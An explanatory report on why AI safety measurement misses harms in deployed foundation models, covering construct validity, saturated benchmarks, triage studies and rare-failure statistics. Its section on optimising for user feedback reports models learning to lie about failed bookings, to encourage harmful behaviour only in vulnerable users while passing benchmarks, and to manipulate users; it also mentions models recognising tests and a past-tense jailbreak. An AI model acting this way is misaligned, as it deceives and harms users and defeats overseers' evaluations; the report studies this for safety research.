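# Unmeasured harms in deployed foundation models: how gaps in risk measurement lead to missing safeguards

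## What does it mean to measure and monitor a model's risks?

A foundation model is a large AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that is trained on broad data and then adapted to many uses by its developer or others. Because the same model may explain a tax form, write software and talk with a lonely person, nobody can list in advance everything that might go wrong with it. Developers therefore rely on measurement. They test a model before release, study how people use it afterwards, and use the results to decide which mitigations it needs. A mitigation is any step that lowers a risk, such as retraining the model, filtering its output, changing the product around it, restricting access or withholding the release.

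In safety engineering, risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the usual process of managing risk in five stages. An organisation plans, which includes deciding how much risk it will accept. It then identifies what could go wrong, analyses the likelihood and severity of each possibility, evaluates the results against the criteria it set at the start, and mitigates until the remaining risk is acceptable. The planning stage is important because it fixes how the organisation will measure success and failure. If the plan omits a harm, the analysis produces no figure for it, so the people who decide on the release can't take its likelihood or severity into account.

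### From a harm to a decision

Suppose a developer worries that its chatbot will give harmful advice to users in distress. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and Pangakis (2024) borrow a four-level scheme from the social sciences for turning such a worry into a number. The background concept is the loose idea, here "harmful advice to someone in distress". The systematised concept is an explicit definition, perhaps "a reply that makes a distressed person more likely to hurt themselves or to avoid help". The measurement instrument is the procedure that applies the definition to particular cases, and the measurements are the results. Wallach and colleagues observe that machine learning researchers and practitioners appear to jump from the loose idea straight to the instrument.

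Our imaginary developer does the same. It writes 500 messages that a distressed user might send, collects the model's replies, and has a second model check each reply for forbidden content, meaning information about dangerous methods or encouragement of self-harm. The share of replies without forbidden content is the metric, a number that stands for a property of the model or its effects. The construct is the property the developer wants to know about, which here is harm to distressed users. The model scores 99%, with 495 replies passing. The developer had required at least 98%, so it releases the model.

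Two of the replies show the problem. One user wrote that her friends were tired of her and that she would stop answering their calls. The model praised her for setting a boundary and offered to keep her company instead, and the grader passed the reply. Another user asked whether the pills he had just taken were dangerous, and the model told him that the amount was toxic and that he should call an ambulance at once. The grader failed that reply because it mentioned a toxic amount. The 99% figure may be nearly right as a count of forbidden content, but it is weak evidence about harm.

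The example is invented, but the scoring question resembles common practice. According to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), researchers generally treat safety as refusal of harmful questions and use automated judges to sort replies into safe and unsafe. Some recent work also measures whether a safe reply is helpful. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 used a pass-or-fail proportion as their main or only metric. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, so most would count a careless reply the same as a potentially fatal one.

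Harm is also hard to define. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison of how ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini responded to prompts related to suicide. All three consistently refused the most dangerous requests, which asked for a method, and answered factual questions that carried very little risk. They differed on prompts between these extremes, such as whether to directly answer a question about the easiest way to buy a firearm in the United States. Researchers cannot measure which model behaved best in such cases until someone defines what counts as harm.

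### The usual checks before a release

A pre-deployment evaluation is a test that a developer or an outside party runs on a model before release. The most common kind uses a fixed test set, or benchmark. Every model gets the same prompts and scoring, so results are easy to repeat and compare. Bengio and colleagues report that companies and governments rely partly on such evaluations to make highly consequential decisions about releases. A benchmark becomes much less useful once most models score near the top, which researchers call saturation.

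In expert testing, people who know the field evaluate the model. A psychiatrist would spot the errors in both replies above, but she can't read millions of conversations. In red teaming, testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and they can adapt their attempts to the model. The results depend on who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds they get and which tools the model can use. Bengio and colleagues warn that a red team's failure to find a risk doesn't mean the risk is low.

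In an A/B test, the developer gives some users a new version while others keep the old one, then compares the two groups. This is the closest of these checks to ordinary use. However, it compares only what the developer chose to record, and ratings or return visits can favour replies that please users but harm them. This weakness mattered in OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025.

A model must pass a launch-blocking evaluation before it is released, while the company only tracks the results of other evaluations. After release, the company may also carry out post-deployment monitoring, which means measuring the system and its effects repeatedly or continuously. The US standards agency NIST divides this monitoring into several categories. A basic measure is prevalence, the share of users, conversations or messages in which a harm or a warning sign occurs.

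### Construct validity

A metric's construct validity is the degree to which it captures its construct. The idea comes from psychological testing, where nobody can observe intelligence or personality directly. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applied it to computer systems that score people. Its clearest example is software used by US healthcare programmes that offer extra support to patients with complex conditions. The programmes were meant for patients with the greatest care needs, but the software predicted care costs instead. Black and white patients with comparable needs had incurred very different costs because they had different access to care. In one system, only 18% of the patients selected for enrolment were Black. More accurate cost predictions would not have fixed this, because the software should have been predicting care needs.

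Jacobs and Wallach distinguish validity from reliability, which is whether the same input gives the same result at different times. One respected New York teacher scored 6 out of 100 for effectiveness one year and 96 the next, a change that reflects the scoring more than his teaching. A reliable metric can still be invalid. They divide validity into seven kinds, applied below to the distressed user.

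- Face validity: do the scores look plausible at all? This is a first sniff test, and subjective.
- Content validity: does the metric cover the whole construct and nothing foreign to it? The forbidden-content question leaves out isolation, false reassurance and the failure to suggest help.
- Convergent validity: do the scores agree with an established measure of the same thing, such as careful ratings by clinicians?
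- Discriminant validity: do the scores track something else? If the wordiest models always win, the test may be rewarding length.
- Predictive validity: do the scores foretell related facts that played no part in the test, such as how users fare a week later?
- Hypothesis validity: do the scores bear out well-founded expectations about the construct, for example that bad advice does more damage to people already in crisis?
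- Consequential validity: what happens when people act on the scores? A developer chasing 100% might train the model to end every conversation that mentions suicide.

No metric passes all of these outright. Validity is a matter of degree, and people have to argue for it with evidence, which they often don't do. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity. Where articles defined what they were measuring, 47.8% of the definitions were contested, and alignment benchmarks often targeted disputed ideas such as "harmlessness".

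Comparing tests that claim to measure the same thing gives more direct evidence. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Safety benchmarks for the same concept often agreed only weakly. One accuracy score from BBQ, a test of social bias, ranked models more like reasoning tests did than like other bias tests did, and it is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases. Desai and colleagues point out that weak agreement alone doesn't show a benchmark is flawed, because two tests may define a broad concept in different but defensible ways. But if a developer runs only one of them, another reasonable test might still have ranked its model quite differently.

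A single score can also blend several properties. HELM Safety is a public suite that averages five safety benchmarks. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined the four of its datasets that might measure a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Three were saturated, with mean pass rates between 0.92 and 0.94. On the fourth, HarmBench, they found that one underlying tendency could not explain which of 81 models passed which of 398 prompts. A statistical model with separate tendencies for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text predicted held-out results better than the best single-tendency model (a prediction error of 0.258 against 0.322). A developer could therefore raise its score by teaching a model not to reproduce copyrighted text, without changing how the model handles dangerous requests.

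### Errors in both directions

Bad measurement can hide risk, exaggerate it, or do both at once. Suppose our developer runs its grader over 1,000 real conversations with distressed users, of which 20 contain harmful advice. The grader flags 50 conversations, and 10 of those contain harmful advice. Its sensitivity, the share of harmful cases it flags, is 50%. Its specificity, the share of harmless cases it does not flag, is about 96% (940 of 980). Its precision, the share of its flags that are harmful cases, is 20%. The developer would estimate prevalence at 5% when it is actually 2%, and would still miss half of the harmful conversations.

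The two errors can also affect different people. COMPAS, a system used in US courts, scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, and it treats a new arrest as evidence of reoffending. Jacobs and Wallach describe an investigation that found COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants high risk more often than white defendants, and wrongly rated white defendants low risk more often than Black defendants. With a chatbot, a false alarm may keep a frightened person from getting a useful answer.

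### Four situations behind a missing safeguard

Sometimes nobody measures a harm at all. A developer may test whether a model gives self-harm instructions but not whether months of conversation draw a user away from her friends. Yu and colleagues classed 170 of their 210 benchmarks as tests of predefined, known risks and only two as tests for entirely unforeseen ones. Bengio and colleagues found that most company frameworks for managing serious risks concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour, and give less attention to harms such as non-consensual intimate imagery.

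A badly measured harm is harder to notice than an unmeasured one because the developer has a score to report. If someone asks the developer whether it tests for harm to distressed users, the developer will say that it does and that the model scored 99%.

Developers lose track of other harms when they measure them only before release. Even if the original result was sound, it no longer reflects current conditions once the company adds a memory feature, teenagers start using the product, or people begin to confide in a writing assistant. Bengio and colleagues say the lack of monitoring and incident reporting also makes it difficult to judge how well current safeguards reduce risk.

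A developer may also detect a harm and fail to act on it. The failure then occurs at the stage Ziosi and colleagues call risk evaluation, where an organisation compares a result with its criteria. Perhaps the developer was only tracking the test, had not decided how much harm was too much, or would have lost customers to a rival by delaying. Accepting a known risk can be reasonable when the available remedy would do more damage. But there is no established way to check a developer's decision to accept a risk before release, as Bengio and colleagues note, so outsiders may have trouble telling a considered decision from neglect.

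The distinction matters because the problems need different fixes. A new test won't help if a company ignored the results of the last one, and a strict release rule based on a poor metric will enforce the wrong standard.

### The evaluation gap

Even for careful developers, performance on pre-deployment tests does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the evaluation gap. Tests often overstate practical usefulness. In one study, an AI agent wrote working code that people still had to fix extensively before a real project could use it. Tests may also understate danger, because models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations.

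Bengio and colleagues trace the gap to three limitations. One is that many benchmarks do not accurately measure the capability they are meant to assess. For example, a model can answer a multiple-choice question correctly by using a shortcut that would fail elsewhere.

Good benchmark scores also do not guarantee good behaviour in use. In one experiment, researchers trained models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as validating false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. The researchers found these errors by testing, so the experiment is better evidence of poorly chosen tests than of harms that only deployment can reveal. In a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, models with strong benchmark results still produced some clinically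 unsafe or ambiguous responses. The Report does not give a rate for these responses.

Testers also can't anticipate every way a model will fail, because people use general-purpose systems in too many ways and small changes in wording can change how a model responds. Researchers have got past models' safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense, a weakness that a test set written entirely in the present tense would miss.

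## Why can a model pass its safety tests and still do harm in use?

Safety testers write the prompts, decide how much information each one contains, fix the form of the answer and choose how to score it. Ordinary users depart from these conditions when they leave out symptoms, ask follow-up questions, misread replies or ignore good advice. Passing a test is evidence about ordinary use only to the extent that the test resembles it, and several experiments have shown where the two differ. Many of these experiments concern medicine, where doctors can often agree in advance on what a good answer would be.

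### Testing the model without the person

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compared how three language models performed on their own with how members of the public performed when using the same models. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about health problems people might face at home, from a common cold to a bleed around the brain. They revised each scenario until they all agreed on the right course of action, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the medical conditions worth considering in each case.

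The researchers then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each used one model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, and the researchers collected 600 responses per group.

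When the models received the full scenario directly, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using those models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the people using the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

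The transcripts show that information was lost at two points. When talking with users, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% to 73.2% of cases, well below their rate when tested alone. One reason is that users didn't tell them enough. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Users then had trouble telling which of the models' suggestions were correct. The models suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. The conditions in users' final answers were correct only slightly more often, at 38.7%.

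The models also made errors. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one got advice to lie down in a dark room, while the other got the correct advice to seek emergency care.

Part of the gap in naming conditions may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, so a model that listed several possibilities had more chances to be right than a person who listed one. Scoring the choice of a course of action doesn't have this problem, because everyone had to pick one of five options. The gap was smaller on that measure, and for Llama 3 it was not statistically significant.

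Bean and colleagues also tested whether a developer could have predicted these results without recruiting anyone, using two common substitutes for human participants. The first was a set of 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. The models usually passed, but their scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using them. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

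The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model instructed to act as a patient. The simulated patients did better than the real ones, choosing the right course of action 57.3% of the time. They were also far too uniform. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose correctly or all ten chose wrongly. When the simulated score for a scenario was ten percentage points higher, the human score was only about two to three points higher on average, and for naming conditions the two scores were unrelated.

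Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so the models are old. The researchers expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether real users would benefit. The participants were also reading about an illness rather than experiencing one, and a frightened person might describe symptoms more or less carefully. The experiment measured decisions, so it is stronger evidence that the models failed to help people than that they injured anyone.

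### When a test overstates danger

Tests that leave out the user can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies released new models with additional safeguards in 2025 because pre-deployment tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Much of the concern rests on written tests, in which leading models have outscored experts on laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. But a novice using such a model still has to ask the right questions, spot the wrong answers and carry out the laboratory work.

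*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a real laboratory in Massachusetts. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that together model the process of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. They got safety training but no protocols, and had to work out which materials they needed. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

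The participants could use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with the safety classifiers switched off. In the last weeks of the study, they could also use GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with internet access but no language model (6.6%), a difference that is not statistically significant. The models did seem to help with parts of the work. In cell culture, 68.8% of the language-model group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, which just missed significance (P = 0.059). The gap was larger, and significant, among participants who attended nearly every session (79.7% against 62.5%). People with language models also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers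 tracked.

The trial could easily have missed a real effect of the models because so few people finished the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the language-model group would finish. Even if language models had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial with the actual completion rates would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

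The participants' experience helps to explain why models with strong test scores gave them so little practical help. The models often produced incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, errors that a novice would struggle to notice. Forty per cent of the language-model group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. Participants who used the models more did no better at cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a hand technique by watching someone do it.

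Studies with human participants can still produce different results if the tasks are done only on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered biology questions and wrote code with or without a language model. Access to a model raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, an odds ratio of 4.16, but scores on a long-form virology test were similar with a model (0.534) and without one (0.582). Together with the laboratory trial, the result suggests that much of the advantage is lost when people move from writing correct answers to making experiments work.

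Hong and colleagues caution that their result is not an estimate of the worst case. Later models may make fewer errors, people are getting more practice with them, and a determined attacker might be more skilled than a paid volunteer. For a developer choosing safeguards in late 2026, the trial is better evidence of how weak written tests are than of how dangerous current models are.

### One message in place of a conversation

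Many health tests for models consist of one message and one reply. This format is convenient because every model gets the same facts, but it leaves out the questions a doctor would ask in a consultation. A dispute over ChatGPT Health shows how much this omission can affect a score.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Within four days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues had collected 960 responses from it for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), which tested how well it judged how urgently a patient needs care. The researchers wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and another with findings such as laboratory results. They varied the patient's race and sex, whether the message mentioned obstacles to care, and whether it included a remark such as a friend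 saying the problem wasn't serious. Three physicians set the correct answers on a scale from A to D: A for monitoring at home, B for seeing a doctor within weeks, C for seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and D for going to the emergency department now.

ChatGPT Health, which ran on a version of GPT-5 mini at the time, under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (51.6%), each time recommending a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours. It also recommended more care than necessary in 64.8% of responses to non-urgent cases.

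All 64 responses behind the emergency figure came from four vignettes covering only two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which acids build up dangerously in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary test with stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, none of the system's 128 responses under-triaged the patient. The system seems to struggle with emergencies that are still developing, but two conditions are too few to show how far this problem extends.

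The format of the prompt also matters. Each prompt required a single-letter answer, even if the system would normally ask a clarifying question. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, ran the same 60 vignettes through six newer models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They kept the medical facts constant and changed the wording of the message, the form of the answer, or both. In the table below, "Patient's wording" means a rewrite in the style of an ordinary message, which a second physician checked against the original.

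| Wording of the message | Form of the answer | Answers in the acceptable range, all 60 vignettes | Emergencies under-triaged, four vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

The overall scores differ by less than six percentage points, while the emergency rate triples. The free-text answers explain much of the difference. For ketoacidosis without laboratory results, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones now, see someone today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't test. Two language models then judged each answer and assigned it a letter. They were instructed to score the main recommendation and ignore any conditions attached to it, so they often chose C. Every under-triaged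 free-text answer received a C.

About 60% of all free-text answers made the advice depend on something the model did not yet know, and 37% asked the patient a question. In ordinary use the patient would reply, and the advice might change. Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that their free-text condition therefore covers only the first turn of a conversation. They propose tests in which researchers script the patient's replies in advance, so that a model can ask its questions before anyone scores its recommendation.

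Free text sometimes makes a model look better. In an earlier experiment by the same team, using their own asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers and in none of the 25 answers that required a letter. GPT-5.2 recommended it in 25 free-text answers and 4 letter answers. Both Claude models got every answer right in both formats. The team first concluded that natural conversation improves triage, but withdrew that general claim after the larger replication pointed the other way.

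The replication has its own weaknesses. The researchers tested the underlying models because ChatGPT Health was unavailable in their region. The models generated a new answer for each format, so the researchers cannot fully separate changes in the advice from changes in the scoring. Only one physician audited the judges, and that physician disagreed with the benchmark about whether the asthma patient needed an emergency department, although Ramaswamy and colleagues had written that no experienced clinician would delay. Some of the apparent error may therefore be disagreement between doctors. The 51.6% figure is weak evidence of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies among its users, but the replication doesn't show that the service is safe.

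It also does not address what may be the most worrying result of the original study. ChatGPT Health could display a banner directing people to a suicide and crisis helpline. Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote a message from a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 variants when the message contained only symptoms and history. When the researchers added normal laboratory results, it appeared in none, although the danger to the patient was the same. A developer who had tested only the version without laboratory results would have recorded a perfect score. Across 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared for only four, and it appeared more reliably for a patient who had not identified a method than for patients who had.

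Tests that give a model all the relevant facts can miss failures that occur when users leave some out. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested the chatbots on 112 vignettes, and each message included every fact needed for a correct decision. Bean and colleagues had found that many real users leave such facts out of their first message. The chatbots also rated their own confidence, and 95.6% of the available ratings were high, including those for all 23 emergencies that they under-triaged, so a user could not have relied on the ratings to tell which answers needed a second opinion.

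Risk can also build up over many messages even when each reply looks acceptable. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that testers should judge the whole interaction, including whatever the system stores in memory and reuses in later sessions. Their article is a perspective piece without new data. Much of the work they cite on long conversations concerns attackers who spread a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages. Experiments with attackers can't show how a relationship will develop between a chatbot and an isolated person who talks to it every evening with no intention of defeating its safeguards.

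### The obvious form of a harm and the subtle one

A developer can test for a harm, find very little of it, and still have a model that causes it in a less recognisable form. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) deliberately produced this situation in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, which examined what a model would learn if a company trained it to earn its users' approval, for example through thumbs-up ratings.

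The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training and behaved well in most of their scenarios. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. In each round, the researchers collected conversations, then trained the model towards replies with positive ratings and away from those with negative ones. The next round used the newly trained version. The conversations covered personal problems, travel bookings, advice about risky choices, and politics.

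Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When simulated users wanted support for drug use or violence, the model learned to encourage them. When its booking tool failed, it learned to claim that the booking had gone through, because users disliked hearing about an error and couldn't see the tool's output.

Not all real users would reward such replies, so the researchers ran a version in which only 2% of simulated users did. These users' background descriptions suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and gave the rest appropriate advice.

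The researchers then ran one public test for toxic language and two for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. The harmful models often scored no worse than the original, and the one that had learned to target 2% of users scored the same. A harm that affects one user in fifty is hard to catch in a small sample, but more prompts of the same kind would not have solved the problem, because the model changed its behaviour in response to signs of a vulnerable user and general-purpose test prompts contain few such signs.

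Two attempted fixes made the tests even less informative. When the researchers mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, the model's test scores improved, but its harmful behaviour in the conversations about personal problems barely declined. Before each training round, they also had GPT-4o mini remove conversations it judged harmful. This often helped, but in the booking scenario the model learned a different harmful behaviour. It stopped lying about failed bookings, which a test for false statements would have recorded as an improvement, and instead talked users out of travelling, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

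The experiment used simulated users, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the set-ups were unrealistic. The models were small by current standards, although the same behaviour emerged in versions of Gemma 2 with up to 27 billion parameters. The experiment therefore shows that training on approval can produce a harm that standard tests miss, but not how often this happens in commercial products. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) later found a similar pattern with a different kind of training. The models they trained to be warm and empathetic, described in the first section, made more errors, but their benchmark scores barely changed.

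Williams and colleagues found that language-model judges could detect overtly harmful replies when given conversations like those used in training, but were worse at detecting subtle steering. Only the developer can run this kind of check, because outsiders don't have the training conversations and so don't know which situations to examine.

### Prompts that nobody would send

Some tests are so unlike ordinary requests that it is unclear what a good score would predict. This is true of many tests of social bias. One common test gives a model the sentence "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients" and asks whom "he" refers to, then repeats the question with "she". A model that gets the right answer more easily when the physician is a man has learned a stereotype. But people rarely ask chatbots to resolve pronouns, and a good score may not predict whether a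 model will avoid stereotypes when people ask it to write stories, as they do in ordinary use.

In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) examined whether results on such tests carry over to more realistic work. They ran three artificial tests of gender and occupation bias on seven models (three sizes of Llama 2 and four of Flan-PaLM). They then asked the same models to write bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a certain job, short profiles of imaginary users of a product, and simple paragraphs for people learning English. For each of 40 occupations, they counted how often the main character was male or female.

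The choice of metric can determine whether a model looks biased, even when the stories being counted are the same. Three metrics summarise the counts of male and female characters in each occupation. "Neutrality" averages how far each occupation is from an even gender split. "Skew" measures whether the model favours men overall, so an excess of women in one job can cancel an excess of men in another. "Stereotype" measures whether the characters match the majority gender in each job. Suppose a model made every nurse a woman, every engineer a man, and so on for all 40 occupations, half of which have a female majority. It would score 1 on neutrality, the worst possible result, and 1 on stereotype, but 0 on skew. If the model made every character male, it would score 1 on neutrality and skew but 0 on stereotype.

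Lum and colleagues compared each artificial test with the realistic tasks on the same measure. Among the three Llama 2 models, the 13-billion-parameter version was the least biased on all three artificial tests. On the realistic tasks, it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons, fewer than the three that a model picked at random would average. Results for the Flan-PaLM models were similarly inconsistent. The realistic tasks also disagreed with each other, so a developer could not have relied on results from bedtime stories to predict bias in user profiles.

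This comparison is coarse because it includes only three or four models in each family, and it covers one type of bias in models that are now several generations old. The researchers also wrote the realistic prompts themselves, without surveying what users ask for. Desai and colleagues found weak agreement among safety benchmarks on a larger scale, which suggests the same conclusion.

Artificial prompts have a further disadvantage: some models behave differently when they recognise a test, so testers could miss dangerous capabilities before a release.

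### Tests that every model passes

On a saturated test, differences between models mean little. Suppose two models score 98.4% and 99.0% on a set of 500 prompts. The difference is three prompts, which could easily come from chance or scoring mistakes. Neither the developer nor a customer can use the result to decide which model is safer.

Language models now achieve nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams, according to Bean and colleagues. The exams presumably still measure medical knowledge, but most leading models have enough of it to pass, and a lack of knowledge in the models was not what held back the people in the experiment. If a developer keeps reporting exam results, its next model will almost certainly do well on them, regardless of what happens to the people who consult it. Three refusal tests in HELM Safety are similarly saturated.

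Replacing an old test with a harder one shows differences between models again, but it doesn't help much if the new test has the same format. A harder medical exam would rank models by how well they handle rare diseases, but it still wouldn't measure whether patients mention the right symptoms.

### The case for standard tests

One advantage of standard tests is speed. Ramaswamy and colleagues obtained their 960 main responses in three days, within a week of the product's launch. The laboratory trial took eight weeks and up to 156 hours of each participant's time. Bean and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024 and published in February 2026, by which time many users had moved to newer models. A company that releases updates every few weeks can't run a large human study on each one.

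Fixed prompts also let researchers study dangerous situations without putting anyone at risk. No ethics committee would approve an experiment that gave suicidal people a deliberately weakened safeguard. A fixed test is easy to repeat, too. If a new version of a model fails prompts that the old version passed, the developer learns something useful, even if nobody knows exactly how the failures would affect users. Ramaswamy and colleagues defended their one-letter format as a way to get results that others could reproduce and score unambiguously.

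The defence is less convincing for comparisons between models. In the triage replication, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score of the six models with the original prompts, at 85.8%. With patients' wording and free-text answers, it scored 76.7% and came fifth. The samples were small and some of the change may be due to chance, but a customer choosing between the models could have reached opposite conclusions from the same 60 cases. In a preliminary run, Fraile Navarro and colleagues placed a paragraph of instructions on clinical reasoning before each message, and GPT-5.3 Instant then scored 90.0%, the highest result in the study. Using the same prompts for every model makes a comparison consistent, but another equally reasonable set might produce a different order.

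A fast, reliable test can still lack construct validity, meaning that it doesn't measure what it is supposed to measure. A model that fails a medical exam probably shouldn't be giving medical advice, so exams can help to screen out unsuitable models. But the experiment by Bean and colleagues shows that passing an exam isn't enough to establish that a model is suitable.

Developers could occasionally run a human study, check which inexpensive standard tests predict its results, and use those tests on the model versions released between studies. They would have to repeat the check as models and users change. It might also show that none of the available tests works, as happened with both the exam questions and the simulated patients. Cost isn't always a good reason to skip the human study. Participants in the medical study received £2.25 each, about £2,900 for all 1,298, not counting the time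 of the doctors and researchers.

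## How common can a harm be before testing notices it?

Even when test prompts closely resemble what users send, a developer may have too few of them to see a rare failure. Safety test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of prompts, while deployed models process billions of requests a day, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. The worked examples below use basic probability to show how much a developer can conclude from a test that finds no failures. Their failure rates, sample sizes and detector accuracies are assumptions, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

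### What a clean test rules out

If a developer sends 1,000 prompts to a model and gets no harmful replies, the model may still fail on rare occasions. If it fails on a proportion p of prompts, the chance of a safe reply to one prompt is 1 − p, and the chance of 1,000 safe replies is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. That chance is 37% for a failure rate of 0.1% and about 5% for a rate of 0.3%. Statisticians conventionally use 5% as the cut-off, so they would conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than about 0.3%, or 1 in 333.

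If n prompts produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. The limit is the failure rate p at which the chance of seeing no failures in n prompts is 5%, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is very close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so np is about 3.

The same reasoning gives the chance that a test will reveal a failure at all.

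| True failure rate | Chance of at least one failure in 1,000 prompts | Prompts needed for a 95% chance of at least one | Failures per day at one billion messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 3,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 300,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.01% | 30 million | 100 |

A 1,000-prompt test would almost certainly miss a failure that occurs once in 100,000 prompts, yet at a billion prompts a day, users would encounter it 10,000 times daily. Even a developer who ran 300,000 prompts and saw one failure would know little about the rate, because the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1 in 54,000 to 1 in 12 million.

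The arithmetic also treats the prompts as independent. If a developer makes 1,000 prompts by changing the names and places in 50 basic scenarios, the model may handle every version of a scenario the same way. In that case, the test rules out little more than a test of 50 prompts would, for which the upper limit is about 6%.

### Test prompts are rarely a sample of real traffic

The rule of three gives a limit on the failure rate in ordinary use only if the developer draws test prompts at random from ordinary use. Developers more often write prompts by hand or select ones likely to cause trouble.

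A targeted test can detect rarer failures than a random sample of the same size. Suppose every failure occurs in conversations about self-harm, which make up 1% of traffic, and all 1,000 test prompts are typical of those conversations. If the test finds no failures, it limits the failure rate to 0.3% of those conversations, or 0.003% of all traffic. A random sample of 1,000 conversations with no failures would limit the rate to only 0.3% of all traffic. But the targeted test puts no limit on failures in conversations about anything else.

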